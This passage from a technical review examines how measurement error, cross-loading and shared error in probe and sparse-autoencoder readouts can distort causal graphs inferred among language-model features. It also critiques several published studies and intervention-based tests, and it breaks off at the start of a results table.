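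Extra information can determine the direction of the effect between refund requests and dissatisfaction. If refund requests also depend on price, and price has no effect on dissatisfaction, the noise specific to price affects the refund measurement but not the dissatisfaction measurement, so refund requests can't cause dissatisfaction. An exact record of refund requests would also determine the direction, because it would contain their own noise and no measurement error. In simulations, Yang and colleagues' method did better than ICA-based LiNGAM, which assumes no latent variables, but they warn that the recovered graph is only as reliable as the estimated mixing of sources.

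Researchers are also studying less restrictive models. *Causal Discovery in Linear Models with Unobserved Variables and Measurement Error* (2024) covers both measurement error and variables that are not measured at all. *Distributional Equivalence in Linear Non-Gaussian Latent-Variable Cyclic Causal Models* (2026) examines which graphs produce the same data when they can contain feedback loops.

### Known errors and unknown interventions

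*Anchored* methods, such as the one Saeed and colleagues apply to gene activity, need a known form of error and one measurement, the anchor, for each latent variable. Suppose an instrument records the activity of gene $i$ correctly with probability $q_i$ and otherwise returns zero. The average product of the readings for genes $i$ and $j$ is then $q_i q_j$ times the average product of their true values, so dividing by $q_i q_j$ recovers the true average. If the latent variables are linear Gaussian, the method recovers the Markov equivalence class of their causal graph, even though the error depends on the true value and is therefore not classical.

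Feature absorption produces false zeros in SAEs. These violate the method's assumptions because they depend on a second feature instead of occurring at random.

Jiang and Aragam (2023), in *Learning nonparametric latent causal graphs with unknown interventions*, require neither linearity nor a known form of error. They assume one intervention on each latent variable, which cuts it off from its usual causes, and the analyst doesn't know which variable each intervention targets. The analyst uses only which pairs of measurements are dependent before and after each intervention, identifying the latent variables from groups of mutually dependent measurements and the arrows from changes in the dependence between groups.

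This recovers the graph except for the direction of some edges, which the paper calls *isolated*. For example, if two variables become independent after an intervention, the target must have been the effect, because the intervention cut the arrow into it. But the analyst doesn't know which variable was the target, so the direction of the edge remains unknown.

The method tolerates noise because independent errors can't make independent variables look dependent. However, it requires each pair of independent latent variables to have a pair of independent measurements. Pure indicators guarantee this, but least-squares probes can violate it. In the two-number example, the probes' readouts correlated at 0.53 even though the features were independent.

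### Learned representations as measurements

Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis*, treat the outputs of representation-learning algorithms as measurements of latent causal variables. They call measurements *causally valid* for a particular calculation if substituting them for the true variables leaves the result unchanged. Validity therefore depends on the calculation. Any one-to-one recoding of a confounder is enough to adjust for it, but recoding the outcome can change the estimated size of an effect. For the partial correlations used in the PC algorithm, an exact linear copy of each feature is valid, but a noisy copy generally isn't.

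They also propose a score, *Test-based Measurement Exclusivity* (T-MEX). The analyst first lists which features each readout should depend on, then tests, for every readout-feature pair, whether the readout depends on the feature when the other features are held fixed. T-MEX is the number of pairs for which the test result contradicts the list, so lower is better.

The usual measure, $R^2$, can't show whether a readout has cross-loading when features are correlated, because even a readout without it predicts any feature that correlates with its own.

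Yao and colleagues tested the score on simulated data with five variables, three of them hidden. The task was to estimate the effect of one observed variable on the other, which required adjusting for the first hidden variable. They compared three representations of that hidden variable: a well-trained one, an undertrained one, and one they had mixed with the other two hidden variables. The table shows averages over 50 datasets.

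| Representation | T-MEX | $R^2$, first variable | $R^2$, second | $R^2$, third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well trained | 0.12 | 0.998 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Undertrained | 1.18 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Deliberately mixed | 2.00 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

For a pure readout, two of the three tests should find nothing, and each gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time. If the remaining test always detects the right variable, the expected score is therefore about 0.10, close to the observed 0.12. The mixed representation failed both tests in every dataset, although its $R^2$ for the unwanted variables was the lowest of the three. The bias in the estimated effect rose and fell with T-MEX, not with $R^2$.

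A second experiment used videos of ants that researchers had randomly exposed to a pathogen or not, and the outcome was whether the ants groomed each other. Among 2,400 models, Yao and colleagues considered those that classified grooming with over 80 per cent accuracy. Those with a T-MEX score of zero gave significantly less biased estimates of the pathogen's effect than those with a score of one (p = 0.0047). This is good evidence that the score detects readouts that respond to the treatment other than through the behaviour, a problem that accuracy misses.

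A good T-MEX score isn't enough to ensure that a causal graph among probes is correct. In the three-variable chain, each noisy readout depends on only one feature, so the readouts would score zero apart from false alarms, yet PC would still add the false edge between the two ends of the chain. T-MEX also can't detect shared error, because it tests each readout separately. In a large sample, it counts a tiny cross-loading the same as a large one. It also requires the true values of the features, so in practice an analyst would have to use labels.

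Yao and colleagues show that an algorithm can return exactly the right graph from representations that mix the variables, so a correct graph doesn't prove that the measurements are good.

### Which assumptions probes meet

The assumption that each readout has one latent parent often fails, because of cross-loadings in probes and absorption in SAEs. Adding more indicators doesn't help if they all contain the same mixture. Suppose every dissatisfaction probe gives lateness 0.29 times the weight it gives dissatisfaction, and every lateness probe does the reverse. All the tetrad constraints within each set would hold, because each set measures a single quantity, but that quantity is a mixture of the two features. The two mixtures would correlate at 0.53 even if the features were independent. Silva and colleagues' assumptions exclude this case as an unlikely coincidence of parameters. With probes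 it is quite likely, since researchers tend to fit them in the same way to the same texts.

Readouts from a single activation are unlikely to have independent errors. If the chain's two dissatisfaction readouts had errors that correlated at 0.5, the readouts would correlate at 0.85 instead of 0.7. The products would then be 0.381 and 0.314, and the analyst would wrongly keep an edge between lateness and refund requests. Dai and colleagues' method would fail less harmfully with least-squares probes on the chain's three noisy numbers. Each readout would contain the noise specific to all three features and all three measurement errors, so no combination of two readouts would be independent of the third. The method would therefore tie all three features, leaving their order unknown.

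Several indicators are easy to obtain, but their errors may be correlated. Suppose four networks each provide a readout with a reliability of 0.5, and all their errors correlate at 0.28, the average that Gorbett and colleagues found between models. Every pair of readouts correlates at 0.64, so all three products in the tetrad test equal 0.41 and the readouts pass the test. The analyst would then recover the concept plus the error shared by all the networks, and mistake this sum for the concept itself. If each feature in the chain had a shared error of this kind, independent of the other features' shared errors, the recovered latent variables would still give a false partial correlation of 0.18 between the ends of the chain.

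Linearity involves two separate questions, since the readouts may be linear in the features while the features affect one another non-linearly. On the readouts, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, offer some theoretical support. They prove that, under certain conditions, the representation a language model uses to predict the next token is approximately

$$f(x) \approx A\,\log p(z \mid x) + b,$$

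where $\log p(z \mid x)$ lists the log-probabilities of each concept's possible values given the text. One condition is that the text almost determines the concepts, which is more plausible for tense than for a customer's mood. The result suggests that a linear readout measures something like the strength of the evidence for a concept. It doesn't imply that concepts affect one another linearly, since the proof allows any dependence between them.

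LiNGAM and Dai and colleagues' method require linear effects with noise that is independent of the cause, and effects between yes-or-no features usually don't meet this requirement. Suppose 10 per cent of satisfied customers and 70 per cent of dissatisfied customers request a refund. The slope is 0.6, and the noise is whatever remains after subtracting 0.6 times dissatisfaction. The noise is 0 or 1 for satisfied customers and −0.6 or 0.4 for dissatisfied ones, so it isn't independent of dissatisfaction. Tetrad constraints require less because they use only covariances. A yes-or-no feature has only two values, and another variable's averages at those two values always lie on a straight line, so the test that conditions on one such feature still works.

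Non-Gaussianity is the assumption that probes are most likely to meet. SAE coefficients, for example, are mostly zero, so their distribution is far from Gaussian. Excess kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are, is zero for a Gaussian variable and about 15 for a yes-or-no feature that is present in 5 per cent of texts. Adding Gaussian error with the same variance as the feature reduces this to about 3.8, which is still easy to detect in a large sample. But the non-Gaussian methods also require linear effects and independent noise, and the sparse features that are furthest from Gaussian may be unlikely to meet those requirements.

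### Training or selecting purer probes

Training can, in principle, remove both cross-loading and shared error. Suppose two features of variance 1 have encoding directions of length 1 with a cosine of 0.5, and each number in the activation has independent noise of variance 1. The shortest weight vectors that give each readout a gain of 1 and no cross-loading produce errors with a variance of 1.33 and a correlation of −0.5.

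The researcher can then add the same vector to both sets of weights, choosing one that is perpendicular to both encoding directions and has a squared length of 0.67. This leaves the gains and cross-loadings unchanged. It adds 0.67 to the variance of each error and to their covariance, which was −0.67, so the errors are now uncorrelated, each with variance 2. Reliability falls from 0.43 to 0.33 because the method adds the same noise to both readouts.

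To do this, the researcher has to know the encoding directions and the covariance of the remaining variation, which requires labels for every correlated concept that matters. With those labels, the researcher could instead correct the covariance matrix of the original readouts, without adding noise. This kind of training also only removes correlations between the errors. The errors consist partly of other features, which may be sparse, so they can still be dependent and violate the assumptions of the non-Gaussian methods.

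A researcher could use fewer labels by collecting candidate readouts from different networks, layers and paraphrases, then discarding those that break the tetrad constraints, as Silva and colleagues do. This should remove a readout that shares error with only one or two others. It can't remove an error or a cross-loading that affects every candidate in the same proportion, as the examples with equal correlations and equal mixtures show. Fitting the probes to texts in which the concepts are independent would reduce the common cross-loadings before selection.

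A measurement from outside the network can help with errors that all the probes share. *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (Vishnubhatla, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studies counties' reports of disaster losses, which can differ systematically from the true damage because of how officials collect the data. Sensors that don't depend on the officials provide a proxy for the damage, and comparing the reports with this proxy makes it possible to estimate the bias. For the reviews, the star rating could play a similar role, since customers choose it before any network processes the text. But the rating measures the customer's dissatisfaction, not the latent feature in the network.

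## Graphs and relations already inferred from feature readouts

Several research groups have published graphs among features, but none used a method that models error in the readouts. How much to trust the graphs' edges therefore depends on where the readouts came from and whether the researchers changed anything inside the network.

### Symptoms that seem to reinforce each other

One theory in psychology explains depression as a network of symptoms that cause one another. For example, guilt lowers mood, which leads to hopelessness, which adds to the guilt. In *Emergence of Psychopathological Computations in Large Language Models*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) looked for such a network in twelve models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They chose six symptoms of depression, such as guilt and low self-esteem, and six opposite symptoms of mania, such as lack of remorse and grandiosity.

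The readouts came from a supervised SAE whose first twelve coefficients were also trained to predict a sentence's symptom labels. Each readout is in effect a linear probe with negative values set to zero. Some training sentences analysed or denied a symptom without expressing it, which makes it harder for a readout to rely on keywords alone.

Each model then answered the same 30 questions about itself over 50 steps. When it answered a question, it saw the other 29 questions with its answers from the previous step, but not its earlier answer to that question. In steps 1 to 25, the researchers steered the model towards one symptom while it answered four of the 30 questions. They stopped steering for steps 26 to 50.

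Steering one symptom raised the readouts of others, mostly within the same diagnosis, and many stayed high after the steering stopped. The researchers drew a graph using J-PCMCI+, which extends the PC algorithm to time series from several experiments. It tested whether each symptom's readout at one step was related to another's at the next step, given other readouts. They repeated the analysis on 1,000 resampled datasets and kept the arrows that appeared in at least 70 per cent of them. Arrows were dense and mostly positive within depression and within mania, and sparse between the two.

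Cross-loading could produce the same two clusters. The training labels allowed several symptoms per sentence, so if guilt and low self-esteem often occurred together, training would have made each readout respond to the other symptom as well. Suppose two features are independent, and each correlates at 0.8 with its own value at the next step. Each readout equals its own feature plus 0.3 times the other, plus independent noise with a quarter of a feature's variance. Each readout then predicts the other's next value, with a partial correlation of 0.10 in both directions after controlling for the predicted readout's own previous value. The experiment had 10 trials for each of 12 steered symptoms and 24 pairs of successive steps per trial. With these 2,880 pairs, a partial correlation of 0.10 is about five standard errors from zero in an ordinary test, so two unrelated features would appear to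 reinforce each other.

Steering doesn't remove this problem. *Exploratory Causal Inference in SAEnce* (Mencattini, Cadei and Locatello, 2025) studies SAE features as outcomes of randomised experiments. Mencattini and colleagues prove that as the sample or the effect grows, the usual tests flag every feature that responds even slightly to the affected outcome, even with a correction for multiple testing. Lee and colleagues steered about as strongly as they could without making the text break down, which makes small cross-loadings easier to detect. Mencattini and colleagues propose finding the feature with the largest effect, holding it fixed and testing the others again. This works fully only if that feature measures the outcome without error, as it does in their numerical illustration.

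Lee and colleagues also allowed each steering variable to have an arrow only to its own symptom. If steering guilt directly raises the depressed-mood readout through cross-loading, the graph has no arrow for that effect. The effect may then appear as an arrow from guilt at the previous step to depressed mood, unless the test holds the steering variable fixed.

The best part of the design is that steering stops after step 25. From then on, only the text of the answers passes from one step to the next, so the persistence of the symptoms shows that this text kept them going. A study that only observed the models couldn't have shown this. The researchers also give examples of answers that express the related symptoms in words, so the spread isn't confined to the readouts.

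But a single persistent tone could explain all of these results. If steering guilt makes the answers generally gloomy, all six depression readouts will rise and stay high without any symptom affecting another. J-PCMCI+ assumes there is no such hidden common cause, an assumption the researchers themselves call strong and often difficult to justify. They also ran the algorithm only on the 25 steered steps, so the data from after steering stopped wasn't used to infer the arrows. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a symptom can spread and persist through a model's own text, but it only weakly supports any particular arrow.

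One improvement would be to score each symptom only from the answers to its own questions. Each score currently combines all 30 answers, so a steered answer about guilt can raise the depressed-mood score in the same step.

Larger models had denser graphs and stronger correlations between successive steps, which the researchers interpret as stronger links between symptoms. More reliable readouts would have a similar effect. If the reliability of every readout rose from 0.4 to 0.8, all the measured correlations between different symptoms would double. But better measurement alone wouldn't explain why larger models also had higher average readouts at step 50.

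### A fidelity score that never touches the network

Lee and colleagues steered the models, and they also estimated the strength of each arrow by changing the inputs to equations they had fitted to the readouts. Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026) rely on fitted equations for their main test in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*.

They averaged the layer-12 activations of GPT-2 Medium over each prompt, trained an SAE with 256 features on the averages, and kept the 64 features that were active most often. They then fitted a separate graph for each of three sets of reasoning questions, using 300 examples per set. Let $C$ be the table of coefficients, with a row for each prompt and a column for each feature, and let $W_{ij}$ be the weight of the arrow from feature $i$ to feature $j$. They chose $W$ to minimise

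$$\|C - CW\|^2 + \lambda_1\|W\|_1 + \lambda_2 h(W).$$

The first term is the squared error of predicting each feature from the others, the second favours small weights, and the third penalises loops. The graphs had 226, 260 and 234 arrows, which is 11 to 13 per cent of the 2,016 that a graph of 64 features can have without loops. The paper describes the graphs as sparse and gives a lower figure, 5.5 to 6.3 per cent, because it divides by all 64 × 64 entries.

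To check the graphs, the researchers set one feature's coefficient to zero and measured the change in the features it points to. They took these changes from the predictions $CW$, not from GPT-2. Because the predictions are linear, setting $C_{ni}$ to zero in prompt $n$ changes the prediction for feature $j$ by exactly $C_{ni}W_{ij}$. The coefficients are never negative, and the researchers counted only arrows with weights above 0.01. The measured effect of feature $i$ is therefore

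$$\Delta_i = \left(\sum_n C_{ni}\right) \times \frac{1}{|D_i|}\sum_{j \in D_i} W_{ij},$$

where $D_i$ is the set of features it points to. This is the feature's total activation times its average outgoing weight. An arrow that came entirely from measurement error would contribute as much as a real one of the same weight.

The *Causal Fidelity Score* compares the effects of 20 features with many outgoing arrows to those of 20 random features. It is the average ratio of these effects, with denominators below 0.001 replaced by 0.001 and ratios capped at 10. The graphs scored 5.65 on average, against 1.03 for a random baseline.

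The cap could explain this difference. A random feature without outgoing arrows has an effect of zero, so its pair usually gets the maximum ratio of 10. If 52 per cent of the random features had no outgoing arrows, and the ratio in every other pair were 1, the score would be about 5.7. Meherab and colleagues acknowledge that many ratios hit the cap for this reason and conclude that the reported score is a lower bound. But the score could be this high even if the chosen features had no larger effects than any other feature with arrows. Under the same assumptions, comparing random features with each other would give about 2.7. The paper reports a baseline of 1.032 on all three datasets, so the researchers probably calculated it differently.

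The readouts also depend on one another by construction. The SAE keeps exactly 13 of its 256 features active for each prompt, so a feature can become active only by displacing another. If all the features were equally common and otherwise unrelated, any two would correlate at −1/255 in whether they are active. The correlation can be strongly negative between two features that often compete for the last of the 13 places. The other 255 features always determine whether a given feature is active, even if the concepts are unrelated.

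The prediction formula has no intercept, which can also create false arrows. Unless the researchers subtract the averages first, unrelated features will seem to predict each other, because their coefficients are never negative. Suppose two unrelated features are each active in 20 per cent of prompts, always with a coefficient of 1. The best weight for predicting one from the other is then 0.2, far above the threshold of 0.01. The directions of the arrows are doubtful too, since minimising squared error makes them depend on the features' scales.

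Meherab and colleagues repeated the analysis with five random seeds and found similar scores, so the procedure gives stable results, but a bias present in every run would be just as stable. The LogiQA data also suggest caution about the interpretation. The prompts from this set of logic puzzles were close to zero words long because the context was stored in a separate field. If GPT-2 received only these prompts, it had almost no reasoning to represent. Yet LogiQA had the highest score, and the paper attributes its chain-like graph to sequential deduction.

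Repeating the test inside GPT-2 would need a different design. All 64 features come from layer 12, and features in one layer can't affect each other while the network reads a prompt, so the arrows can at best describe which topics and formats occur together in the questions.

### Arrows between tokens and between layers

The same restriction applies to features at different tokens. Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, learn the features and the graph together. In their model, the activation at token $t$ is a linear function of the features, $x_t = g(z_t)$, and the features follow

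$$z_t = \sum_{\tau} B_\tau z_{t-\tau} + M z_t + \epsilon_t.$$

The matrices $B_\tau$ contain the effects of earlier tokens and $M$ the effects within a token.

They first tested the method on simulated data with known matrices, and it recovered both accurately. In larger simulations, with 128 to 1,024 dimensions, the recovered features correlated with the true ones at about 0.9. Few studies in this literature compare their results with a known graph. However, the simulated activations followed the model's own equations, which have no term for error in $x_t$. Unlike measurement error, the noise $\epsilon_t$ is part of the features and influences later ones. The simulations therefore don't show how well the method works on noisy readouts, in which false lagged edges can appear.

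Song and colleagues then applied the method to Pythia-160M, using 50 million tokens of ordinary text and lags of up to 20 tokens. The resulting graph had an arrow from a feature for "appeals" to a feature for "affirmed" in legal documents, and another from nationality adjectives to the nouns that follow them. To measure how clearly the legal relation stood out, they divided its weight by the standard deviation of all the weights. This ratio was 19.95 for their method and 0.54 for a regression on ordinary SAE features. But their method penalises the size of the weights, which pushes most of them towards zero and shrinks the standard deviation. If the regression had no such penalty, part of the difference comes from the penalty rather than from a better graph.

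The arrows plausibly describe legal and journalistic writing, but they can't be direct effects in the network. When the network processes existing text, a layer-6 feature at "appeals" has no route to a layer-6 feature at "affirmed". The two can be related only through shared inputs from lower layers and through the text itself. In Lee and colleagues' task, however, the model's previous answers are part of its input, so one step can affect the next.

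In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a graph with arrows between layers from SAE features of Gemma 2 2B. They drew an arrow from a feature to one in the next layer if the two correlated above 0.9 across the tokens of a prompt. They discarded features active in more than 1 per cent of ordinary tokens and grouped the remaining connected features into components. Some components corresponded to countries, others to relations such as "capital city".

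Independent measurement error would mostly remove arrows from this graph, since two readouts with reliabilities of 0.85 can't correlate above 0.85. False arrows are more likely to come from sparsity. If two features are active only at the token "China", their correlation over the prompt is exactly 1, even if they represent different things. Much of one layer's activation also carries over into the next, so two connected features may be a single feature measured twice.

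Deng and colleagues did intervene in the network. For a prompt about the capital of China, they set the features in the China component to zero and amplified those in the Nigeria component, and the model answered "Abuja" instead of "Beijing". These swaps succeeded in 96 per cent of cases for facts about countries, 75 per cent for translations and 48 per cent for changes to verbs. They used prompts worded differently from those they had used to find the components, which is a good safeguard against chance patterns in one prompt.

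These results are strong evidence that the groups of features matter to the output. The intervention doesn't test the arrows, because it changes every feature in a component at once and uses the graph only to determine which features belong to that component. Reversing all the arrows, or removing any that aren't needed to keep a component connected, would leave the results unchanged.

### Angles between the weights of moral probes

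Some researchers compare the probes' weight vectors instead of their readouts. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, fitted probes for six moral concepts, including care, fairness and loyalty, mainly in OLMo-2 1B, a small open model. Each probe was trained on 32 pairs of sentences, one moral and one neutral, with similar topics and structure. In the middle layers, the weight vectors for different concepts had an average cosine similarity of about 0.26. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model distinguishes the concepts but also represents something they have in common.

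A control supports part of this conclusion. Six probes for non-moral concepts, such as tense and sentiment, had an average cosine of only 0.013 when fitted in the same way, so fitting a probe doesn't by itself produce a cosine of 0.26.

Reusing the same neutral sentences for every concept can produce an even larger cosine between probes. In another control, six non-moral probes that shared one neutral set had an average cosine of 0.53. A geometric argument gives nearly the same number for probes computed as differences of means. If two concepts and the neutral set are unrelated, their average activations are roughly equally far apart and form a nearly equilateral triangle. The two probes are the sides that start at the neutral corner, and they meet at about 60 degrees, which has a cosine of 0.5. The moral probes avoid this because each concept has its own neutral sentences.

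The controls don't establish what the moral probes share. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that it could be emotional charge, since moral sentences tend to be emotional and the study had no matched control for this. The probes could also be similar because the concepts occur together in the sentences, since an act of cruelty is often also unfair. In the two-number example with noise of variance 1, a correlation of 0.26 between the concepts is enough to give the probes' weights the same cosine.

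The cosine also depends on how the researcher estimates the directions. On the same sentences at the first layer, probe weights gave an average of 0.22 and differences of means gave 0.41.

To check the stability of the directions, Reblitz-Richardson resampled the 32 pairs and refitted the probes. In the middle and later layers, the new directions nearly always had an average cosine above 0.8 with the original ones. But each resample contains on average about 63 per cent of the original pairs and no new ones, so this test measures how much the directions depend on which of the 32 pairs are included, not how much they depend on the way the pairs were written.

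A second set of texts, published moral vignettes, provides a harder test. Reblitz-Richardson also estimated directions from these in the larger OLMo-2 7B, using five vignettes for each concept. Directions for the same concept from the two sets of texts had cosines of only 0.07 to 0.21, while directions for different concepts from the original texts had an average cosine of 0.41 by the same method, though at another layer. The choice of texts therefore seems to affect a direction at least as much as the choice of concept. But an estimate from five vignettes is noisy, which lowers the cosine, so the directions may agree better than these cosines suggest.

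Reblitz-Richardson takes the positive agreement as evidence that the directions reflect the model rather than one dataset. That inference is reasonable for the moral component the directions share, but this component alone would make any two moral directions agree somewhat. Comparing the care direction from one dataset with the fairness direction from the other would show how much of the agreement is specific to each concept.

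The study also looked for two clusters of concepts that moral psychologists expect, those that protect individuals and those that bind groups together. It found no sign of them, but six concepts can be split into two sets of three in only ten ways. The smallest possible p-value was therefore 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

Even an exact cosine isn't an edge in a causal graph. It is symmetric, so it can't show which concept affects the other, and it doesn't hold the other concepts fixed. It equals the correlation between two readouts only if the activations have equal variance in every direction. Reblitz-Richardson presents the geometry as a description of the representation and calls the study's causal checks preliminary.

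The cosine between two probes' weight vectors gives the exact effect of moving the activation along one vector on the other probe's readout. If both vectors have length 1 and their cosine is 0.26, moving the activation by 1 along the first raises the second readout by 0.26. This happens whether or not the network relates the two concepts, so a researcher who steers along probe weights could mistake it for a causal effect.

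### The missing check against a known graph

Seven arXiv searches found no study that fits a measurement-error model to feature readouts, infers a graph from the corrected data and compares that graph with a known one. The searches didn't cover news or other websites, so such a study may exist elsewhere.

Some studies address parts of the problem of recovering causal graphs from noisy feature measurements. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) treats a model's measured internal support for an answer as the true support plus classical error. It derives the direction of the resulting bias, but for a regression rather than a graph. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) recovers hidden factors from simulated causal systems with 16 to 128 variables, some with added Gaussian noise. The noise made little difference to the reported score, but that score measures how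 well the method recovers the factors, not the arrows between them.

To test whether their method could recover concepts, Liu and colleagues simulated five yes-or-no concepts with a random causal graph and trained a network on data generated from them. The simulation would need to be changed to test for false edges, because they set the expected number of edges to 10, the maximum for five variables, so every pair already has a true edge.

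A simulation of this kind would be suitable if its graph had fewer arrows. A researcher could fit probes to the simulated data and run PC on the readouts' covariance matrix with and without the label-based correction. The comparison would show how many false edges the correction removes and how many true ones it loses. The experiment would take little compute and would test the correction on errors made by real probes instead of errors drawn from a formula.

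## Testing edges by intervening on features

Causal discovery usually has to rely on observed data because, for example, customers can't write the same review twice under different conditions. With a neural network, researchers can rerun the same text with one activation changed. The published graphs among features relied little on such interventions for their arrows.

### Testing a single edge

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the lateness feature at layer 10 of a network affects the refund-request feature at layer 20. The test has five steps:

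1. Run the network on a review and read the refund feature at layer 20 with a probe.
2. Run it again on the same review, adding a fixed multiple of the lateness direction to the activation at layer 10.
3. Read the refund feature again and subtract the first readout from the second.
4. Repeat this for many reviews and average the differences.
5. Do the same with random directions of equal length, and accept the effect only if it lies outside the range that they produce.

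The researcher chooses the change to lateness at layer 10, so nothing in the reviews can be a common cause of that change and the refund readout at layer 20. The influence must run from layer 10 to layer 20, because later layers can't affect earlier ones while the network processes a text. Refund requests at layer 10 could still influence lateness at layer 20, so each node in the graph needs a layer as well as a concept.

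The refund feature is still measured with error, but both runs use the same text, so most of that error is unchanged by the push and cancels in the subtraction. The remaining difference is $\Delta r = M\,\Delta z$, plus any change in the unlabelled part of the activation, where $M$ again contains the gains and cross-loadings of the probes at layer 20. A gain of 0.5 halves the measured effect, and cross-loading can create a false effect. For example, if lateness raises dissatisfaction by 0.8 and has no effect on refund requests, the reading of a refund probe with a cross-loading of 0.2 on dissatisfaction still rises by 0.16. An analyst who has estimated $M$ from labelled texts can correct both distortions by multiplying the changes in the readings by $M^{-1}$, without knowing the error variances.

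Random directions are a weak control. In an activation of 4,096 numbers, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, with the direction of any particular feature, so pushing along it barely changes any feature. The comparison rules out the possibility that any push of that size would have worked, but not the possibility that some related feature, rather than lateness, produced the effect. Pushing along the direction of a related concept would be a stricter control.

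### One push moves several features

Let $g_k$ be the vector along which the later layers read feature $k$, so that the network's own value for the feature is $g_k \cdot h$. Adding $\alpha v$ to the activation changes every feature at once, each by $\alpha\, g_k \cdot v$. If the later feature responds to feature $k$ with slope $\beta_k$, the measured effect per unit of $\alpha$ is

$$y(v) = \sum_k \beta_k\,(g_k \cdot v).$$

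The researcher wants one of these slopes but measures a mixture of all the edges whose starting features overlap with $v$.

In the two-number example, the least-squares probe for dissatisfaction had weights (0.467, 0.133). Suppose the later layers read dissatisfaction from the first number and lateness from the second. Pushing along the probe's weights far enough to raise dissatisfaction by 1 also raises lateness by 0.29 (0.133/0.467). If only lateness affects refund requests, with a slope of 0.8, the researcher measures an effect of 0.23 and wrongly attributes it to dissatisfaction.

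Pushing along more directions can separate the edges. Let $S$ be the table of overlaps, with entries $S_{ik} = g_k \cdot v_i$. The measured effects are $y = S\beta$. The researcher can solve for $\beta$ if $S$ is known, the responses are linear at the chosen step size, and $S$ has full column rank. Full column rank requires at least as many independent pushes as there are features that the pushes move and that affect the measured response. In the example, a push of $\alpha = 1$ along the dissatisfaction weights has an effect of 0.107, and one along the lateness weights (0.133, 0.467) has an effect of 0.373. Solving the two equations gives the correct slopes, 0 and 0.8.

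This can't work for a whole SAE dictionary, which typically has many times more directions than the activation has dimensions. It can work for a short list of features if the others don't change or don't matter. Filling in $S$ is also difficult. Reading other probes immediately after the push doesn't help, because this only measures the overlap between probe weights, and later layers may read the features along different vectors.

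Pushing along a feature's encoding direction avoids some of the trouble, because it moves only that feature if the network reads its features without interference. Even then, pushing along a probe's weights can also move other features, which fits the failure of least-squares directions in *Pretty Linear Liars*. So can pushing along a difference of means from correlated texts, which in the example moves lateness half as much as dissatisfaction.

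*Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) illustrates how much a push can spread. The experimenters took texts about a mathematical concept, pushed along the vector of its parent concept, and read 136 concepts. The parent moved more than its relatives on average, but its median rank among the 136 was only between 17th and 48th. Some of the larger movements may be real effects of the parent, which a ranking can't separate from overlap. A strong negative push raised the readouts of all the concepts, so the linear formula no longer held.

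Mueller and colleagues' steering experiments also had side effects, but they added up almost exactly, as the formula requires. In other cases the features may be inseparable. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a clinical example in which age and disease were so closely coupled that neither could be suppressed on its own.

### Sparse feature circuits

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) built graphs whose edges come from effects inside the network. They used SAEs for the attention, MLP (the non-linear part of each layer) and main activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Each SAE coefficient and each *error term*, the part of an activation that the SAE fails to rebuild, is a node in the graph.

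The inputs come in pairs, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". The outcome $m$ is the difference in log-probability between "are" and "is". For an edge from an earlier node $u$ to a later node $d$, the method estimates how much $m$ changes when $u$ takes its value from the other sentence, counting only the influence that goes from $u$ to $d$ without passing through another node:

$$(u_{\text{other}} - u)\times\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\Big|_{\text{nodes between fixed}}\times\frac{\partial m}{\partial d}.$$

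Suppose the plural-noun feature rises by 2, each unit of it raises a verb feature by 0.5, and each unit of the verb feature raises $m$ by 0.3. The edge between the two features then has a weight of 2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.3. An edge to a feature that does not affect the output gets a weight of zero, so the graph describes only the relations among features that matter for one task.

The error nodes matter because holding SAE features fixed, like holding a noisy copy fixed, may not fully block a chain. Suppose lateness affects refund requests only through dissatisfaction, with a total effect of 0.64, and the SAE features capture 70 per cent of the dissatisfaction signal. If we held only those features fixed, the other 30 per cent would still carry some of the effect, and lateness would appear to have a direct effect of 0.19 on refund requests. Holding the error node fixed as well would reduce this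 to zero.

However, these error nodes can't correct a feature's label. In the absorption example, one SAE feature stood for both "short" and "starts with s", and the SAE rebuilt the activation perfectly. The error node would be zero, even though the feature labeled "starts with s" doesn't activate on "short". Marks and colleagues know the coefficients exactly, so measurement error arises only when someone interprets a coefficient as a measure of a concept.

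The researchers checked the circuits by replacing every node outside a circuit with its average value and measuring how much of the model's performance on verb agreement remained. They left out the first third of the network, where features respond to specific words. About 100 nodes in Pythia and 500 in Gemma accounted for most of the performance. Circuits of neurons needed about 1,500 nodes in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma to account for half. This comparison favors the features, because a single error node can carry a whole vector of information that the features don't explain. Removing the error nodes for the main activations severely disrupted the model. The circuits small enough to annotate by hand, with 86 and 223 nodes, accounted for only about a fifth of the performance.

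In a second, more practical test, the researchers trained a classifier on biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, then removed the features in its circuit that a person judged irrelevant to the job. In Pythia, accuracy on a balanced test set rose from 61.9 to 88.5 per cent, while removing random features had no effect. This is strong evidence that the method finds features that matter. But both tests remove nodes, so they provide little evidence about whether the individual arrows between those nodes are right.

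### How precisely interventions reach their target

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured how well common intervention methods change one property and leave another alone. They used BERT, an early language model, and sentences such as "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", where the model has to choose between "locks" and "lock". The methods were meant to change the grammatical number of the subject (boy) and preserve that of the other noun (keys).

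Canby and colleagues measured the result with separate *validation probes*. They trained these probes on sentences not used for the interventions, chosen so that the two numbers were independent, which should reduce cross-loading. *Completeness* measures how close the probe's output for the target gets to the intended value. *Selectivity* is 1 minus the change in the other property divided by the largest possible change. *Reliability* is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity. The table gives the last-layer scores at each method's best setting.

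| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
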